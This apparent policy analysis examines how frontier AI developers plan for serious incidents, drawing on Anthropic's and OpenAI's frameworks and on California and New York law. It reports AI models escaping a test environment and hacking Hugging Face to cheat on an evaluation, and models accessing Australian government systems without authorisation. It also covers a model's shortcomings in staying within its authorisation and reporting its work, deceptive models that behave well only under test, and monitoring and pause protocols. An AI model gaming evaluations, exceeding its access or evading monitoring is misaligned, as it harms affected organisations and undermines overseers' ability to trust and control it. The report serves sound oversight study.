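# Why safety roadmaps at AI developers rarely budget for a serious incident

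## What it means to budget for an incident

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer research questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry safety body, counts the forum's six members as frontier developers: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies could also qualify. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also covers policies from xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere and Magic.

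AI developers publish plans for keeping their models from causing severe harm. Sometimes an emergency interrupts the plan, and people who meant to spend the next quarter on safety research work on the emergency instead. Budgeting for an incident means setting aside resources, such as money and staff time, before one happens. Money is often not the scarcest of these.

### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits the most severe risks from its models. Under its rules, if a model can do X, the developer applies safeguard Y before going further. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that work in sequence. The first, a capability threshold, marks a dangerous ability, such as PhD-level skill in biology that could help someone make a weapon. When a model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards and then applies the second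 threshold, which is whether the residual risk (the risk that remains despite the safeguards) is low enough to release the model or train it further. Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks in late 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts eleven companies that have since followed Anthropic.

A safety roadmap is a list of dated safety goals. By January 1, 2027, for example, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help.

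An incident response plan is a procedure for detecting, containing, reporting and recovering from an incident. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws heavily on cybersecurity to outline what such a plan might contain for AI models. The plan lists the scenarios that call for action and the signs that would reveal them, names the members of the response team, and specifies who makes which decisions.

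The framework applies when a new capability appears, the roadmap follows the calendar, and the response plan takes effect when an incident occurs. Because the triggers differ, a company can write all three carefully without ever checking them against each other. The response plan may put engineers on call whose whole year the roadmap has already assigned to other work.

### What counts as a serious incident

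A serious incident is an event involving a model that causes severe harm, comes close to causing it, or forces the developer to change its plans at once. The last part of the definition matters because safety frameworks deal with catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum puts the bar at severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Events far below that bar can still wreck a schedule. (Legal definitions draw the line elsewhere again.)

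Serious incidents come in three kinds, which can overlap. One is an accident, in which a model does harm that nobody intended. In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites and systems without authorisation, according to Young (2026) in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*. The breaches affected four public bodies, including Services Australia and the Victorian Department of Health.

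In a misuse event, people deliberately use a model to do harm. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it has already seen coordinated, sophisticated attempts to use its systems for espionage.

A failed evaluation is a safety test that upsets the plan. One way this happens is that the test works and finds a problem with the model. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that can browse the web and operate apps by itself. Young quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

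Or the test may turn out not to measure what the developer relied on it to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that they did so to cheat on an evaluation. A score obtained by cheating is poor evidence of the ability under test. The break-in itself was also an accident. An invalid test can hurt a plan more than a bad result does, because the developer has to reopen every earlier decision that relied on the test.

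O'Brien and colleagues gave several reasons in 2023 to doubt that better testing could make all this rare. The first, that the tools for assessing risk were immature, is the only one that goes away as testing matures. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems, or attackers, that no laboratory reproduces. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Some harms take a long time to develop. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as connecting it to new tools, so the model people are using a year later is more capable than the one the developer tested.

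### Prevention, response and recovery

Prevention makes an incident less likely. Response limits the damage during an incident, and recovery gets systems and people working safely and normally again. Recovery includes finding the root cause, repairing the model, restoring service and changing whatever allowed the incident to happen.

Cybersecurity has used a similar division for years. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts the work into six functions. Three of them (govern, identify, protect) prevent some incidents and prepare for the rest. The other three (detect, respond, recover) deal with incidents that occur. The guidance assumes that another incident will happen and that only its timing is uncertain. According to the guidance,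 incidents were fairly rare when the previous edition came out in 2012, and organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Ordinary cybersecurity is an imperfect guide to AI, but the comparison is close here because both of the OpenAI accidents above were computer intrusions.

Recovery usually takes up the most time in an incident schedule. A developer can cut off access to a model in an afternoon. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company restricts use of its model after a single emergency meeting, then needs several months before it can lift the restriction. Recovery was also slow in the Hugging Face case. Five weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI was still pausing some model work and had delayed its Astra model while it re-examined its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw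 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Prevention remains just as important. O'Brien and colleagues accept that good safety engineering means trying to design out a hazard before planning how to respond to it. They argue that developers should do both because the possible harm is extreme and developers cannot foresee everything a model will do, even with testing.

### Five things a plan can reserve

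A contingency reserve is anything a planner holds back for events that may not happen. Five reserves matter here.

The first is time in the schedule. Suppose a safety team of ten has 120 person-months in a year, and the goals on its roadmap need all of them. An incident then takes six people away for two months. The team loses 12 person-months and finishes at least 1.2 months late, or later if those six were the only ones who understood the hardest goal. If the planners had promised 108 person-months of work, they would have met every date.

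The right size for the reserve depends on how likely the incident is, but the average loss is a bad guide. In this example, the team loses 12 person-months if the incident happens, so with a one-in-two chance of that, the average loss is 6. A team that sets aside only 6 person-months will be 6 short whenever the incident happens.

Money is the most familiar reserve. The Frontier Model Forum calls incident response resource-intensive and lists lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors as possible outside help. Helping those affected also takes money. Young reports that after the Australian breaches, OpenAI said it would fund cybersecurity measures, give the affected agencies dedicated support and set up a taskforce on the risks from advanced AI agents. A large company can find the money when it needs it, but without a reserve, managers have to decide during the emergency which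 other work will lose funding.

Trained people are harder to find at short notice. O'Brien and colleagues want a response team that draws on security, AI development, legal, communications and business staff, with outside experts for subjects such as biology. They suggest basing it in a security operations centre, a team that typically monitors an organisation's systems around the clock. Nelson and colleagues allow for responders who are on staff, on contract or on call. Training should cover the most likely events and the worst ones. It should also prepare people for behaviour that nobody has identified yet, by teaching them how to judge severity, what to restrict while they investigate and whom to call at any hour.

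A plan can also reserve authority by settling beforehand who may stop or withdraw a model. This takes little effort to write down and saves hours of argument during an incident, when time is short. O'Brien and colleagues leave the exact division of powers to each developer but raise the choices involved. Some decisions, such as blocking an output that explains how to design a new pathogen, are too urgent to wait for a human. Others could be open to many people, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. Somebody also has to hold the power when the senior executives can't be reached.

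The pressure not to use that authority grows as a model becomes more successful. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. Withdrawing a model that emergency services or energy companies have built into their work could itself cause harm and send customers to a competitor.

The fifth reserve, a technical fallback, therefore makes the fourth easier to use. A developer with an older model ready can move customers back to it. The developer can keep the newest model running for a short list of safety-critical users, or arrange in advance for those users to fall back on ordinary software or human operators. Before withdrawing a model completely, a developer can also block particular users, limit how often anyone may call the model, switch off features or forbid risky applications.

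An older model used as a fallback may share the fault, in which case the developer has to withdraw both. O'Brien and colleagues also restrict their scheme to models that a company serves through an interface it controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy and the company cannot shut it down.

Falling back is easiest when a model fails an evaluation before release, because customers can stay on the model they have. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. An accident involving the model everyone already uses is much harder to handle.

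### The claim, and how to test it

The claim under test is that frontier developers rarely set aside any of these five things for a serious incident when they publish dated plans for safety work. They may still have response plans, and several now say they do. But a developer with a good response plan may still publish a schedule that holds only if nothing goes wrong.

One reasonable objection to treating this as a fault is that a roadmap can change. Anthropic states that its own is subject to change, and in May 2026 it postponed one security target by four and a half months to free resources for another. Revising a date openly is better than pretending to meet it. But if a developer can make room for an incident only by revising its roadmap, every incident will take resources from other safety work.

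Another objection comes from the logic of safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum values their if-then form partly because it spares developers from investing in safeguards too early. That is sensible where the danger depends on an ability that a developer can see approaching. It is much less convincing for incidents because, by the forum's own account, extreme risks typically give so little warning that developers may not have time to react.

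The hardest objection to answer is that a company may keep slack in its internal schedules without publishing it. Anthropic, for example, redacts parts of its public roadmap and gives the full version to its employees and board. A published plan that doesn't mention slack is therefore weak evidence about what the company has set aside, though it is better evidence about what outsiders can hold the company to.

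With those limits in mind, the same three questions apply to every plan, law, score and case.

1. Have the planners named the incident? A general remark that plans may change is not enough. They need to have written down an event, such as the theft of a model or the collapse of a key safety test, and what it would do to the rest of the plan.
2. Have they reserved anything for it? That means weeks, a sum, a team, a named decision-maker or a working older model. A duty to report incidents does not count, since, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, such a duty does not by itself create the capacity to respond.
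3. Has anyone tested the reserve, in an exercise or in a real event?

The third question is the easiest to neglect, because an untested procedure looks the same on paper as a tested one. OpenAI became aware of the Australian problem in mid-August 2026. Young reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the company first told the government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. An exercise in reaching a foreign government quickly would probably have exposed that weakness.

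## What the developers' own plans say about failure

Anthropic publishes both a safety framework and a dated roadmap, so its documents are a good place to look for a written reserve. The framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has gone through nine versions since September 2023. Version 2.2 contained its most explicit provision for failure, which Anthropic has since removed.

### A promise to rehearse

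Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a "Readiness" commitment to develop internal procedures for incidents. Anthropic named three: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and the discovery of a severe jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in a model already in use, which might require Anthropic to restrict access to it. The company also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready.

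That answers two of the three questions well, since Anthropic named the incidents and promised a test. Elsewhere in version 2.2, it reserved authority and a technical fallback. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve quicker substitutes, such as blocking certain answers or handing a dangerous subject to a weaker model. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one. If the danger was theft, it would delete the weights.

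Under Version 2.2, Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely below it. An inconclusive test would then risk delaying the release rather than harming the public.

The policy was weaker on people and time. Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of employees to work on its stronger security standard, but they would be doing everyday security work, and the policy kept none of them free for an emergency. Anthropic promised only to warn staff that training might have to pause, and it thought the harshest measures would rarely be necessary.

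Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late, and that the delay gave its teams time to do the tests better. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, in effect adding slack after missing a date. The same revision dropped the first policy's sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous thresholds, because Anthropic concluded that its methods couldn't support a precise figure.

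Anthropic removed the readiness commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. That version's governance section lists seven commitments, none of them about incident procedures or exercises. Version 3.4, in force since July, adds an eighth commitment, to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. The trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's board.

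Anthropic does not explain in its changelog why it removed the exercises in February. The entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate post, in which Anthropic (2026) says its general aim was to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. The entry for version 3.4, from July, is more detailed, with five numbered changes and a note about corrections to typos and formatting.

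The most likely explanation is that Anthropic moved its incident response procedures to another document. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet a new California law, and said the framework covered how the company responds to safety incidents. Two months later, in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy to its most central measures and deal with legal requirements separately. Moving the procedures out would fit that approach.

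It is less clear whether the exercises moved too. Anthropic's summaries of the compliance framework, in the December announcement and the July 2026 edition of its transparency hub, mention incident response but not exercises. Anthropic may have kept the commitment to rehearse internally, or it may have let it lapse. When it welcomed the Californian law, Anthropic argued that compulsory transparency would stop developers from quietly abandoning such commitments later. The readiness item is a fair example of this problem, even if the work continues.

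Anthropic still has ways to respond. In the hub, Anthropic (2026) describes an emergency alerting and response system that staff can use when they learn of a potentially harmful use of its services. In safeguard plans from October 2024, it described procedures for patching jailbreaks quickly and said staff could change the model's standing instructions as a stopgap if a patch wasn't ready.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is stronger on disclosure after a failure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering any roadmap goals it missed and any noteworthy departures from its safety practices, including temporary ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also ensure that the policy has sufficient resources. These duties make a failure harder to hide, but they don't require Anthropic to set aside resources for one.

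### The roadmap, goal by goal

Version 3.0 also required a roadmap. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic listed five dated goals. The last column below shows which stage of an incident each goal would mainly help with.

| Goal | Target date | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Prevention, through public policy |
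| Fully automate the investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Detection, with some response |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Detection |
| Publish policy options on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Prevention, through public policy |
| Complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Prevention |

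Of the projects in Anthropic's roadmap, the automated investigator comes closest to incident response. It would trace patterns across many users and conversations, starting with possible cyber attacks on some of the company's products. If it works, it should also free human investigators for other work, which is probably the closest the roadmap comes to creating spare staff.

The central records are mainly for spotting theft, sabotage and misbehaviour by employees or AI models. After an incident, they would also help investigators reconstruct what happened.

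None of the five goals concerns containing an incident, restoring a service or practising either. However, if Anthropic's models come to offer much more help with biological or chemical weapons, the company plans to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early and respond to them.

A gap in any published plan is weak evidence about what the developer does in private, especially in Anthropic's case, because the company presents its roadmap as only some of its highest-priority goals.

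The security goal allows for some shortfall, because Anthropic needs to finish only a strong majority of the list. If an incident took engineers away for a month, managers could drop the least important items and still meet the target on time.

A developer can also admit that a plan may fail by stating how confident it is in the plan. Anthropic's short descriptions of its current goals don't give a confidence level, but *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of its earlier goals, which does. Anthropic was highly confident about two goals due on 1 April 2026, which required it to write an internal report and to start some projects. It was only moderately confident that it could automate its red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses), because progress in research is hard to predict. It was also only moderately confident about using interpretability (the study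 of what happens inside a model) in its safety assessments, because applying those techniques to a new model might take longer than the release date allowed.

The reasons Anthropic gives all concern the difficulty of the work. It doesn't mention the chance that an incident will pull people away from that work.

### What happened to the earlier goals

Five goals left the roadmap between February and October 2026, which makes a small but useful record of how such plans fare.

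Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. It had promised an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months.

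The internal report on how long to keep customers' data was also early, by three days. Anthropic had said it would then either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and in May it chose not to set one. It was starting a major project on the subject and thought other internal processes would keep it moving. That may be right, but outsiders lost a date they could check.

A third goal covered two long-range security projects. The first was to explore how Anthropic would work on isolated networks under extreme security. Its first phase, an inventory of components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. In May, Anthropic postponed this target to 30 September because it expected a larger safety benefit from its main security goal. Early discussions had also made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. Anthropic met the new date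 and judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", but it had put little effort into physical security, again in favour of other work. The second project, a way to check that an output came from a particular set of weights, kept its original September date.

Anthropic also met its policy goal. It had promised a set of proposals for managing AI risks across the industry by 1 July, and it counts its Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), as those proposals. On 8 July it said it would set a replacement goal. It added two new policy goals on 19 October, so the roadmap had no policy goal for more than three months.

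Alignment is the work of making models behave as their developers intend. The roadmap's alignment goal was to keep Claude, Anthropic's model, in line with the published constitution that describes its intended character. The goal was due on 1 October, and on 19 October Anthropic retired it and reported mixed results. The company had kept the constitution up to date and assessed its models against it, but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic hasn't yet set a new alignment goal, so one of the roadmap's main areas has no target date.

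Eight months is a short period, and Anthropic deserves credit for keeping a log that allows this scrutiny. The log records no changes caused by an incident, so it can't show how well the roadmap would accommodate one. It does show that when something more urgent comes up, the company takes resources from a less urgent safety project. In May Anthropic had time to choose which project would lose resources. During an incident it would have to choose quickly, and it might need the people working on its most urgent goal.

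There is a decent argument for leaving slack out of public dates. Anthropic wants its roadmap to act as a "forcing function", with public deadlines that push departments to cooperate on work that may conflict with commercial priorities. If everyone knows a January deadline really means March, the push is weaker. The company also says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out. But managers could keep individual dates tight and still hold back some staff time across the programme.

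The timing makes a reserve more valuable than it would be in an ordinary software plan. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. Two are due on 1 January, and the main security goal isn't due until July. If an incident took up December, the January work would slip into the period it was supposed to prepare for.

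### OpenAI's response plan

OpenAI outlines its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in section 2.6 of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets Californian and European law. The framework mainly covers risks of severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The response plan is broader, and a separate plan covers cybersecurity.

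OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams contain the incident and look for the root cause. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes, checks whether it has to tell the authorities and holds a retrospective "if needed".

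This is a recognisable incident response process, but outsiders can't judge much from it. The outline doesn't specify the severity levels, the size of the response teams, the time allowed for each step or who can order the withdrawal of a model. It also doesn't mention exercises, or any money or time set aside.

More promisingly, when OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk under the framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Further training, new uses of the model or a serious incident can lead to a new assessment. A developer that writes down in advance what would undermine its safety case has done some of the planning for a failed evaluation.

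OpenAI gave more detail in a survey answer that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an advocacy group's assessment of AI companies. It said it had response leads and on-call staff across several functions, and could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide or switch off features such as tool use. It said it had returned to an earlier version within the past year, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. So OpenAI has reserved some staff and a technical fallback that has worked in practice. That was an easy case, though, because the earlier version was available and didn't have the fault.

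OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's older safety framework, faced a harder test in August 2026. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could no longer rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It reported this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it was sure that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

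A threshold that a model may cross within days of testing is hard to fit into a quarterly plan. This result and the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to start changing its framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the company's main security document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs a broader approach than the current framework offers.

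Of these documents, the same August post most clearly reserves the authority to pause a model's activity. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

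The rule makes uncertainty itself the reason to stop, which matters because people are reluctant to interrupt expensive work on uncertain evidence. OpenAI has also committed computing capacity to the monitoring system, roughly 20 units for every 100 used to run the monitored models. That capacity is in constant use for detection, so it isn't a reserve for recovery.

In November OpenAI went further on containment. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), though a fast stop doesn't shorten the recovery afterwards. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI's underlying post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has a separate section on incident response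 and disclosure.

Incidents may also start to affect whether training can continue. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Its early guidelines include investigating cases in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI is still working on a framework to make the guidelines standard practice.

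Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

### The other developers

Less evidence is available about the other large developers. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It found none at Anthropic or OpenAI either, but both have since published the compliance documents described above.

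The institute did find some related promises, but they concern what a company tells other people and set aside no resources for an incident. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Meta reported every quarter on threats to its social platforms but published nothing similar about its frontier models. xAI said it intended to publish updates on its risk policies, without saying whether these would cover misuse or misbehaving models.

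Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An early warning from a competitor could give a developer some extra time. The institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice.

Microsoft and Amazon have also published safety frameworks. Such frameworks are unlikely to include spare weeks or a recovery budget, since METR defines them as protocols for keeping risk at an acceptable level. A roadmap or response plan is more likely to include such a reserve.

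Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most specific answers in the same survey. It said it could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also said it had a written emergency plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and contacts at government agencies it could reach within 24 hours. It reported holding at least one full live drill, but its brief answers don't describe how the drill went. Even so, they weaken the argument that companies must keep their emergency plans secret for security, because a company can disclose that it has a commander and a roster and has held a drill without telling attackers anything useful.

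### Pausing, and how it came to depend on competitors

The early frameworks did contain one powerful contingency plan, which was to stop. GovAI explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Suppose a new model is ready in June but its safeguards are three months late. Under a commitment to pause, Anthropic would hold the model until September, but without one it may release the model in June and leave people exposed to the risk for three months. The commitment gave safety work spare time without extra staff, because the release would wait however long the safeguards took.

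Version 2.2 also applied this to training. If a model needed the stronger security standard and Anthropic hadn't met it, the company would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it had. The commitment applied when safeguards were missing, not when an accident happened, so it covered only part of what can go wrong. The readiness procedures were supposed to deal with much of the rest.

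Version 3.0 removed the unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it said, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

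Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations involving what it calls highly capable models. These are roughly models that could replace its entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress. The first situation is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

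In the case between these, a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no commitment to delay in this case, although the pressure to hurry is probably greatest here. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the April 2025 version has stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the same update allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The article adds that people had already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards.

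Critics mainly complain that Anthropic's change gave up a promise that was supposed to hold under pressure. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He replies that the old policy was never as binding as it looked. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

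That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. A company that breaks a clear promise has to explain itself in public, so the promise is worth something even when the company is free to rewrite it. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Under the current wording, it would "strongly consider" pausing. Nobody doubted that it was allowed to pause, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance when it will.

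Every developer can also use the same argument, and if each refuses to stop until the others do, none will. Anthropic recognises this danger and hopes its conditional commitments will help avoid a race to the bottom. In the long run, it wants outside bodies to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report behind it.

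The collective argument concerns a developer that holds back for a long time while others overtake it, so it is much weaker when the problem is a company's own incident. A developer whose model has just escaped a test environment may need only a few weeks to find out why, and it has good reason to take them whatever its competitors are doing. Anthropic could promise to stop after an event like that without changing the rest of version 3.4. Its current commitments to delay depend on the state of the race, and an accident doesn't trigger them.

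OpenAI's conduct in August is evidence for both sides. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while its competitors were free to continue. That supports Anthropic's view that a company can stop without having promised to. But OpenAI also had to review its suspended research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and it reported great cost and delays to its research. A developer could do some of that sorting before an incident, when there is less time pressure.

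## What the law makes developers prepare

Anthropic could drop its public promise to rehearse for incidents because nobody had required it to make one. California, New York and the European Union now have rules for frontier developers that are harder to get out of. Most of the rules on incidents cover reporting them to a government. The rules on what a developer must prepare beforehand are shorter and much less specific.

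### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

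- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

A critical safety incident, which a developer has to report, is any of these events:

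- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

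Only the last kind of incident can happen without harm to anyone. Legislators narrowed the definition late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Others removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

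The law doesn't cover many of the events that can wreck a safety roadmap. A failed evaluation, for example, usually doesn't count as a critical safety incident.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers have to report too, but only large ones face a penalty if they don't.

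Before an incident, a large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The eighth is "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and the law adds no further detail. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their compliance documents partly to meet the framework requirement, which helps explain why the documents outline a response process but don't give team sizes or recovery times.

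SB 53 could still make a plan stronger in one way, by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that wrote an annual drill into its framework would therefore have to hold the drill. But this also gives the company a reason to keep its framework vague and avoid commitments it could be penalized for breaking. Each penalty is also small, at no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that could face it.

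A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule might not have required Anthropic to explain why its exercises disappeared from its Responsible Scaling Policy, since the company keeps a separate framework for compliance.

Outsiders will learn little from the incident reports. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page by the emergency office Cal OES, links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts all these filings from public records requests.

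Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. In August 2026, the state's register of such documents, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed that due date but no filed report. The first summary may show how many incidents met the definition, but the law doesn't require it to cover how well developers responded.

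### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The start date had not changed again by 24 October 2026, when the text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* on the legal database Public.Law was last checked.

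New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California does, but its deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

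New York's wording on preparation is slightly stronger, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects, including incident response. Large developers must also give the state a named contact and two alternates for official inquiries, which would help officials reach a company during an emergency. The state must also set up a proper channel for incident reports. Without one, a company could still do what OpenAI did in Australia, where it sent its first warning to a public mailbox.

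### The European Union

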